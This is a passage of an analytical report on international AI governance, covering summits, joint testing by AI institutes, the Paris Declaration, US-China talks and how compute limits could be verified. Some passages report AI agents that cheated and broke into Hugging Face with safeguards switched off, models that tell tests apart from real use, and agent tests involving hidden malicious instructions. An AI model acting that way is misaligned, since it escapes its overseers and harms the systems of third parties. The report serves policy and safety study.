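Both countries rejoined the signatories at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where more than 80 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. The declaration contained only voluntary initiatives. Several companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The summit series now had about 50 more signatories than at Bletchley, but much less of its focus was on catastrophic risk.

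In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"; India had called the summit's seven themes chakras), the French AI safety organisation CeSIA expects states and companies to ignore or circumvent voluntary principles. It wants an "IAEA for AI" that would set common red lines and check whether they are respected. The summit declarations support this prediction better than the Seoul pledges do, because the pledges were precise enough to change what some companies published.

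The scientific report that began at Bletchley has outlasted the summits' interest in safety. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write with advice from a panel nominated by governments. The first full edition, in January 2025, involved 96 experts, and 30 countries, including China, nominated panel members. The second appeared in February 2026. Like the UN panel that Bengio now co-chairs, the report summarises research without recommending policies, but it covers only general-purpose AI. The second edition warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release, which is a problem for every proposal that relies on testing.

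### How the institutes test together

The testing network consists of bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its pilot exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages.

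The procedure mattered more than the scores. According to the pilot report by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the teams used two testing platforms and recorded details such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers and the maximum length of an answer. If two governments get different scores for the same model, these records help them work out whether the difference comes from their methods.

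Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The resulting report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili. The United States remained a member but is not listed as a participant in this exercise or the next one.

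The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so a successful fraud harmed nobody. Each task belonged to one of three types:

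- The user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. To pass, the agent had to refuse.
- The user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. The agent had to do the job and ignore the instruction.
- The request was harmless but risky, for example because two people in the address book had the same name. The agent had to avoid the risk or ask for clarification.

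The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. In the earlier exercise on languages, where models only answered questions, some results reached 99 per cent. The models and tasks differed, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because an agent failed a task if it refused a harmless request. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks, partly because of faulty translations and tools.

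The most important result for international testing was that automatic graders often disagreed with human ones. Two further models judged every run, and people then checked their verdicts. One model disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually too lenient, and in one case classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on automatic grading could therefore certify an agent as safer than it is, especially for people who don't use English. Human graders also disagreed with each other on ambiguous cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor.

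Britain led the other strand, on hacking. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it tested two open models on 119 security exercises. The teams started from the same settings and then changed one at a time, such as the amount of text an agent could process or the tools it could use, to measure how each change affected the agent's success. This matters because a rule about dangerous hacking ability would be easy to evade if a developer could lower a model's score by choosing the settings.

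The exercises spread testing skills less widely than the membership list suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's documented role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and graded answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, so money alone does not explain the pattern. The reports may also omit some of the work. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each one lead part of an exercise. Otherwise a country such as Kenya can help with other governments' tests for years and still be unable to check a model that its own hospitals use.

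### Why "safety" left the name

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and stressed that public trust helps businesses adopt AI. Politics probably played a part as well, since it is easier for the American government to stay in a network devoted to measurement than in one devoted to safety. Earlier that year Britain had renamed its own body the AI Security Institute, and the United States had turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

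The members have since agreed on eight points about how to conduct and report a test, which the British institute, AISI, published in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For instance, evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they start, report enough detail for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. The members have not agreed on which results would make a model too dangerous to release, and a common method cannot restrain anyone until somebody makes that decision.

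The network finished its first practical guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is for independent evaluators and mostly covers automatically graded tests of a model's abilities. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, although the accident involved agents with a tendency to cheat. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

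### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 governments, companies and research groups signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the declaration that Macron later wanted to make a condition of market access. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three commitments:

1. Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
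2. Everyone involved in AI will take responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose known risks and install ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
3. All three groups will share information and set up early warnings. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The promise about shutdowns is the most useful, because it covers unreleased models such as OpenAI's prototype, to which the EU's AI Act may not apply. But OpenAI's inaction in June showed that developers also need a rule about when to shut a model down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

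The declaration is not legally binding, and much of its wording would oblige nobody even in a treaty. Developers will support independent evaluation where "appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows little outside testing today need not change. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise has no effect in a country without such standards. On incidents, they only see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

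The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch list of 10 November added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. The French version of the text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version doesn't contain the word. This difference has little practical effect because neither government attached a verification scheme to the commitments.

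Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google's absence is a serious gap in a scheme for comparing frontier models.

Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed that their AI institutes would share methods for testing and security. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no rights or obligations, which is why the two countries' ministers could conclude it at a single meeting.

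### China's absence and the needs of a later treaty

China signed the Bletchley declaration and helped choose advisers for the International AI Safety Report, but it does not belong to the testing network. In February 2025 it presented a counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The network's members can test Chinese models with public weights, and the American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. But the members cannot examine models that Chinese companies keep to themselves, and China has little reason to accept the results of tests that its rivals designed.

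Supporters of a treaty also have reason to want the network's work to continue, because Bengio's licences and OpenAI's capability threshold would both require tests that give the same result whoever runs them. Nuclear inspectors can rely on their figures because laboratories agree on how to measure plutonium. AI evaluators are far from that kind of agreement. If the judge scoring a test is wrong about a quarter of the time, no government could fairly use the result to accuse another of breaking a treaty.

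The ban on nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent. In 1976, while governments were still far from agreeing on a comprehensive ban, a group of scientific experts in Geneva began working out how to detect underground explosions with seismic stations around the world. They ran their first large trial in 1984, and states adopted the test ban treaty in 1996. American and Soviet scientists both took part, so neither side later had to trust a method that the other had invented. The AI network has no such arrangement with China.

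The treaty still has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and have detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

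## The case against global authority over AI

The United States belongs to the testing network but opposes any international body with power over AI developers. It prefers national oversight and direct talks with China. Some scholars also doubt that a single global institution would work, for reasons largely unrelated to American interests.

### What the American government has said

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The General Assembly had created its scientific panel and Dialogue a month earlier. Kratsios argued that a good future with AI depends on "the independence and sovereignty of nations" rather than on bureaucratic management.

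President Donald Trump took the same position before the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes his policy as "encourage it, not rein it in". iNews24, a South Korean news site, reports that he would deal with any harm through the existing legal system rather than new international rules. At the Security Council the next day, the American delegation opposed any new global structure.

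*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Kratsios wrote that month that the country was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a domestic framework for companies to manage the risks of their models with the government. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in May that everything the companies did with the government was voluntary. Trump also proposed an international safety project in his 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, where he promised an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He seems to object more to foreigners deciding what American developers may do than to cooperation.

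### Sovereignty, rivalry, censorship and growth

The argument from sovereignty is partly about accountability. If an American regulator makes a bad decision, Congress or the courts can correct it, and voters can remove the government responsible. They would have no such power over an international agency, whose board might include unelected governments. This is a good argument against letting an agency license models, but a weaker one against common tests or incident reports, which leave the decisions with national governments.

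The second reason is competition with China. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Inspectors might leak secrets to a rival, and a country with a free press and whistleblowers would find it harder to cheat than a closed one. But the lead may be smaller than Trump suggests. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, writes that Silicon Valley was shocked by how close Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to American ones. If she is right, the United States would lose more of its advantage through restraint, but it would also have more reason to want limits on Chinese models, which American law cannot impose.

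American officials also fear that global rules would bring censorship. Vice President Vance promised in Paris in February 2025 that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so the members of an agency with China on its board might well disagree about what "safe" means. OpenAI's 2023 plan avoided this problem by leaving questions of speech to each country. Neither Guterres's six elements nor the Norwegian and Finnish call mentions what a model may say, but an agency's mandate can grow once it exists.

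The last reason to oppose a global authority is that it could slow growth. Trump told the UN that he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". A global regulator that wrongly blocked a medical system would deprive every country of it, whereas under national rules patients elsewhere could still use it and the country that blocked it could learn from its mistake. National rules work well for harms that stay within one country but badly for agents that reach computers in other countries, because the most permissive country's choices then put its neighbours at risk too.

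Trump also thinks people exaggerate the danger. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI safety advocates' warnings to those about climate change. But he had told Fox News in May that "we want to have some guardrails". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went further and asked the Security Council for the kind of international coordination that the US government distrusts.

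### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a central AI organisation with many separate ones. They drew on the history of other international regimes and found arguments on both sides.

A central body would have more political power and be more efficient. Governments would need to send experts to only one place, which matters most to those with few experts. A small state that wants to follow AI governance today needs people at the Dialogue in Geneva and New York, at WAICO in Shanghai and at whichever summit comes next.

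A central institution may be slow and brittle. The first round of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in 1947, took 23 countries less than a year, while the Uruguay Round took more than 120 countries over seven years. The World Trade Organization, which came out of that round, has proved brittle. Its appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and no other court could simply take over its work. A central body also has difficulty combining strict rules with wide membership, because strict rules discourage states from joining.

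Other effects depend on how states design the institution. When there are several bodies, governments can take an issue to whichever one suits them, a practice called "forum shopping". This helps states that want to avoid obligations, but it can also help those that want stronger ones. In the 1990s, supporters of a ban on landmines gave up on the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva, where any member could block a decision, and negotiated a treaty outside it.

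Separate bodies can also work against each other. The ozone treaty encouraged companies to replace CFCs with chemicals called HFCs, which created a problem for climate negotiators because HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, states agreed to phase down HFCs, so the two regimes resolved the conflict without a common authority, though it took them a long time.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or proved inadequate. The number of bodies has since grown, but none took part in the response to the Hugging Face breach. The scholars' caution supports starting with narrow institutions, but not the American refusal to consider any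 global authority, because they objected to particular designs.

### Whether AI spreads too easily to control

Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely for practical reasons. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that he could see the political appeal of a comprehensive ban, but verifying one was practically impossible. States may keep their most advanced work secret. AI also has many users, often has both civilian and military uses, spreads quickly, and can be built into many other kinds of systems. He added that the Pentagon's view would matter a great deal, since the American military understands how hard AI is to control.

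Most of Kozyulin's objection applies to finished models, which anyone with the weights can copy. It is weaker for training frontier models, which still requires large data centres. A comprehensive ban would have to cover both, but a licence for large training runs would not, so the objection is stronger against the most ambitious proposals than against an agency that only monitored the biggest data centres.

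This objection also applies to some bilateral deals. Two governments that agreed to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would have the same problem once a developer in either country published the weights.

### Direct talks from Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a polite meeting that produced no joint statement or project. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American controls on chip exports.

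The two sides had also sent different kinds of people. The White House and the State Department led an American team of technical experts. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the other side, though China's science ministry and internet regulator took part as supporting agencies.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the leaders of the two countries had agreed on this, but they did so in a statement, not a treaty. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), points out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

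Official talks then lapsed. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the talks' revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released publicly. Anthropic later refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, he and Xi agreed to open a dialogue between their governments. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May.

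The Chinese announcement of the China-US AI dialogue gave no details on scope. Bessent said the purpose was to agree on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", and expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Trump, however, said it was hard to put up guardrails while the two countries were competing. American senators also disagreed about the talks. Semafor quotes James Lankford, a Republican, who favoured them, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who thought they would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

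### The state visit and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent's timetable slipped. In early September, Xiao was still complaining that the two countries had held no official talks on AI for more than two years. Their negotiators discussed it later that month at trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also describes the dialogue and the channel. It adds that both leaders agreed to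 say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Neither government had said by 17 November who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

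The best reason for such a channel is to prevent misunderstandings. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Washington could calm them. But American officials could explain the break-in only if they knew what had happened, and the company itself might not know yet. In July, OpenAI took about a week after the attack to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

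Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. It does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules that day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

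The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but there is little evidence for it. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later only of major operations, which might still allow an army to let a drone choose a single target. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

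### What the talks should cover

Three proposals for the talks, two American and one Chinese, all assume that the two countries will go on competing. The first American proposal is a July 2026 commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, published the second, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the day before the Beijing summit. The Chinese proposal is Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), from September.

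| | MacCarthy and Schonander | Singer | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Hacking, weapons, and unreliable models that could damage infrastructure | Extreme risks, starting with how to test for them | Misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and wider effects on jobs, education and children |
| Form | Regular exchange among technical experts, without a treaty or shared norms | Official talks informed by frontier developers | Official talks, a joint technical working group and emergency contact points |
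| Chips and sanctions | Keep them out of the talks | Do not ease chip controls in return for safety promises | Avoid new restrictions just before a meeting |
| Other countries | Perhaps a wider network later, without power to regulate | The two countries lay the foundation for global measures | Could host meetings of scientists |

MacCarthy and Schonander make the most modest proposal. They adopt an idea from Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, that the two countries should act in parallel. Each would show the other how it tests models and reduces risks, then adopt whatever it found useful. Neither would make any promises, so nobody would have to check compliance. The approach suits safeguards that a country would want anyway, such as testing whether models can help with biological weapons. But it cannot slow a race in which each side would hold back only if the other did too.

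They also advise the United States not to use the talks to press China to restrict open-source models, since China would see this as an attempt to hold it back. China probably would react that way. But criminal groups can easily get powerful models when the weights are published, so following this advice would make it hard for the talks to achieve the purpose Bessent gave for them.

Singer thinks the conversation has become possible because China now takes extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark considered the results similar to his company's. Singer would let the two sides compare how they organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave, but not share the prompts that extract sensitive data or the biological knowledge that makes a test realistic. This seems wise, although it means each side would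 have to take some of the other's results on trust.

Xiao asks for more, including lists of infrastructure that AI-enabled attacks should spare. She thinks the main obstacles are political and argues that new sanctions shortly before a meeting would make it harder for experts to talk. The American authors think that safety can be kept separate from the dispute over chips. Events in the autumn partly support each view. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and the presidents met anyway. But Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, and they can easily take over a meeting about safety, as happened in Geneva.

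### States outside the room

The main objection to relying on two-party talks is that they leave out most of the people an accident could harm. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports talks with the United States, but AI Safety China reports her view that AI governance must include the Global South and cannot become a closed club. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would extend the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia, and then take it to the UN. President Macron told the General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers. According to iNews24, he proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open frontier model. That would make them less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers, but it would not protect them from other countries' AI agents.

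National rules have a similar gap. A German prosecutor dealing with a hacked website may find that the suspect's servers, staff and records are all in California. The EU's fines give it little leverage over a developer that does no business in Europe.

An episode in June 2026 is good evidence for both sides. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with additional safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later the American government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. No international agency is likely to act that fast, but foreign users lost the model through a decision their governments had no part in. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users.

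Some defenders of bilateral talks, including Singer and researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argue that a wider agreement has to start somewhere. The researchers believe that only the two countries have the resources and convening power to lead the world towards an effective framework. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states then used the negotiations to win stronger promises of nuclear disarmament and of access to civilian nuclear technology, but they did not get the two powers to accept mandatory inspections.

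## Whether an AI agreement could be verified

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier training, each would need to check that nobody in the other country was hiding a large training run, that declared runs followed the rules, and that the models in use had the required safeguards. Each check needs its own methods. A satellite photograph can reveal a data centre, for instance, but not what its computers are calculating.

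### Finding undeclared chips

A registry would record every AI chip from the factory onwards, with its owner and location. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight plans for verifying AI agreements and find such a registry in seven of them. They think it would work for new chips because few companies are involved. Only three, for example, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

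Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect that a closer search would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how officials could check a registered chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip must be less than 750 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The technology exists, but export control officials don't use this method yet.

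Cloud companies could report customers who rent unusual amounts of computing power, much as banks report suspicious payments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this comparison doesn't hold for developers that own their chips, because they don't go through an intermediary.

Undeclared data centres still need cooling and electricity. A data centre above about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

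Electricity records can't reliably distinguish data centres from paper mills or cryptocurrency mines, which also draw power steadily day and night. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 when all data centres above 0.1 megawatts are counted.

Whistleblowers could reveal what satellite images don't show. If 200 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With 20 people it would be only 18 per cent, and fewer people will need to know as AI systems do more of the research. An agreement would also have to give informants somewhere safe to go.

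### How large a forbidden run would be

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, well above the level needed for satellite images to be reliable.

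If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same ability by a factor of three each year, about 3,200 chips drawing 4.5 megawatts would be enough after two years. To keep banning equally capable models, the parties to an agreement would have to lower its threshold, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

Existing laws and proposals set thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand. Some ban training runs above the threshold, while others only impose duties on the developer.

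| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Chips for a 100-day run | Power | Chips for the same ability two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Bans in two of the eight plans | 290,000 | 400 MW | 32,000 |
| 10²⁶ | California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | 29,000 | 40 MW | 3,200 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | 2,900 | 4 MW | 320 |
| 10²⁴ | The ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 290 | 0.4 MW | 32 |

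Even today, satellite images would reliably reveal training runs only at the two highest thresholds. The plans with the strictest limits therefore depend most on registries and informants. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Training frontier models may already take less computation than regulators assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June.

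In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Another user replied that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more. The disclosure doesn't show that anyone could build the best model on a small cluster, but it makes a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ hard to defend.

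### Checking declared runs

Inspectors at a declared data centre could count the chips, install cameras and measure the power use. They still couldn't tell a useful model from a dangerous one, because developers train both on the same hardware. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check the training itself:

1. From time to time, software built into each chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
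2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer has to match every snapshot to a training record.
4. Together they rerun parts of the training to check that the record really leads to the snapshot.

Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of chips. Suppose a company with a million chips secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip in the run is 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. To have the same chance of catching a run on 3,200 chips, they would have to check about 940. Both figures assume that nobody can forge or erase the snapshots.

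Inspectors could use the records to learn how much computation was used and whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks. They could also run agreed tests on the finished model. But reruns of the training rarely match the original exactly, because chips can round numbers differently when they do the same sums in a different order. Inspectors have to allow for small differences without letting cheaters use that allowance to hide violations.

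Shavit's design has open problems. One is who would make the software that takes the snapshots, since Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American chip company's software, and Americans would distrust a Chinese version. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. The record gives inspectors raw evidence, but they must still check the calculations, and the method can't find undeclared clusters.

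Chips could also enforce some rules themselves. Under one scheme, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new digital licence. This would reduce the need for visits by inspectors, but many older chips lack the necessary security features, and an owner has years to tamper with a chip in private.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore combines six layers of verification, some on the chip, some in separate devices such as network taps and power sensors, and some relying on people. A cheater might defeat one layer but would struggle to defeat all six at once. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a site was doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that its operator cut the power. That would be technically reliable, but a government would need considerable resolve to switch off a large data centre because of doubt alone.

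### Checking models in use

A company might get a model approved with safeguards and then run a different version. To check, inspectors could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved model, pick some of the company's recorded answers at random and see whether that model reproduces them. They could also buy access under ordinary names and try known ways around the safeguards, and they could start doing this today.

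Neither check would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had switched off its safeguards for an internal test. To check internal use, inspectors would need the company's own records, including which safeguards were on during each run. Developers already keep many such records, so an agreement could require them to preserve the records and show them to inspectors.

Downloadable models are a separate problem because users can remove the safeguards. Shavit accepts this limit, because checking every personal computer would require intolerable surveillance. An agreement could realistically require approval before a model is published, but not compliance by everyone who later downloads it.

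### What compute limits miss

Distributed training lets a developer spread a run over several sites. If the 29,000 chips in the example were split among 30 buildings, each building would draw less than 1.5 megawatts. Distributed training has so far been inefficient because distant sites exchange data slowly, but methods that need less communication are improving. Chip registries are better than satellite images for monitoring distributed training because they count chips wherever they are.

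Reinforcement learning creates a different gap in verification. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which looks from outside like running the model for customers. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a separate limit for such training, at a tenth of its limit for the whole run, but inspectors would need detailed workload records to enforce it.

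A developer can also avoid most of the computation by starting from someone else's model. It can download a published model and train it further, or train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model to improve several small open models. A rule could also count the computation behind the original model, but only if inspectors knew where the answers came from.

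The remaining option is to restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, and both facts should help inspectors. As AI systems do more of the research, inspectors will learn less from monitoring those people and will need to rely more on monitoring chips. But small experiments can produce useful ideas, so restrictions on research would be much harder to verify than a limit on large training runs.

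A pause would become harder to police over time, even if everyone respected it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that stop at the same frontier while their computing power keeps growing. The more chips a country has, the faster it could catch up with the frontier in secret, and the less time its rival has to respond. In Gan's calculations, halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last until about month 32. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the model is a good argument for limiting new chips as well as the size of training runs.

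### Protecting company secrets

Inspection could reveal how to build the models an agreement is meant to control. In Shavit's scheme, developers would first show inspectors only hashes, short codes calculated from their files. A hash reveals almost nothing about a file, but the developer can't later substitute another file without changing the hash. The training reruns could then take place on secure computers, which the developer's data would never leave.

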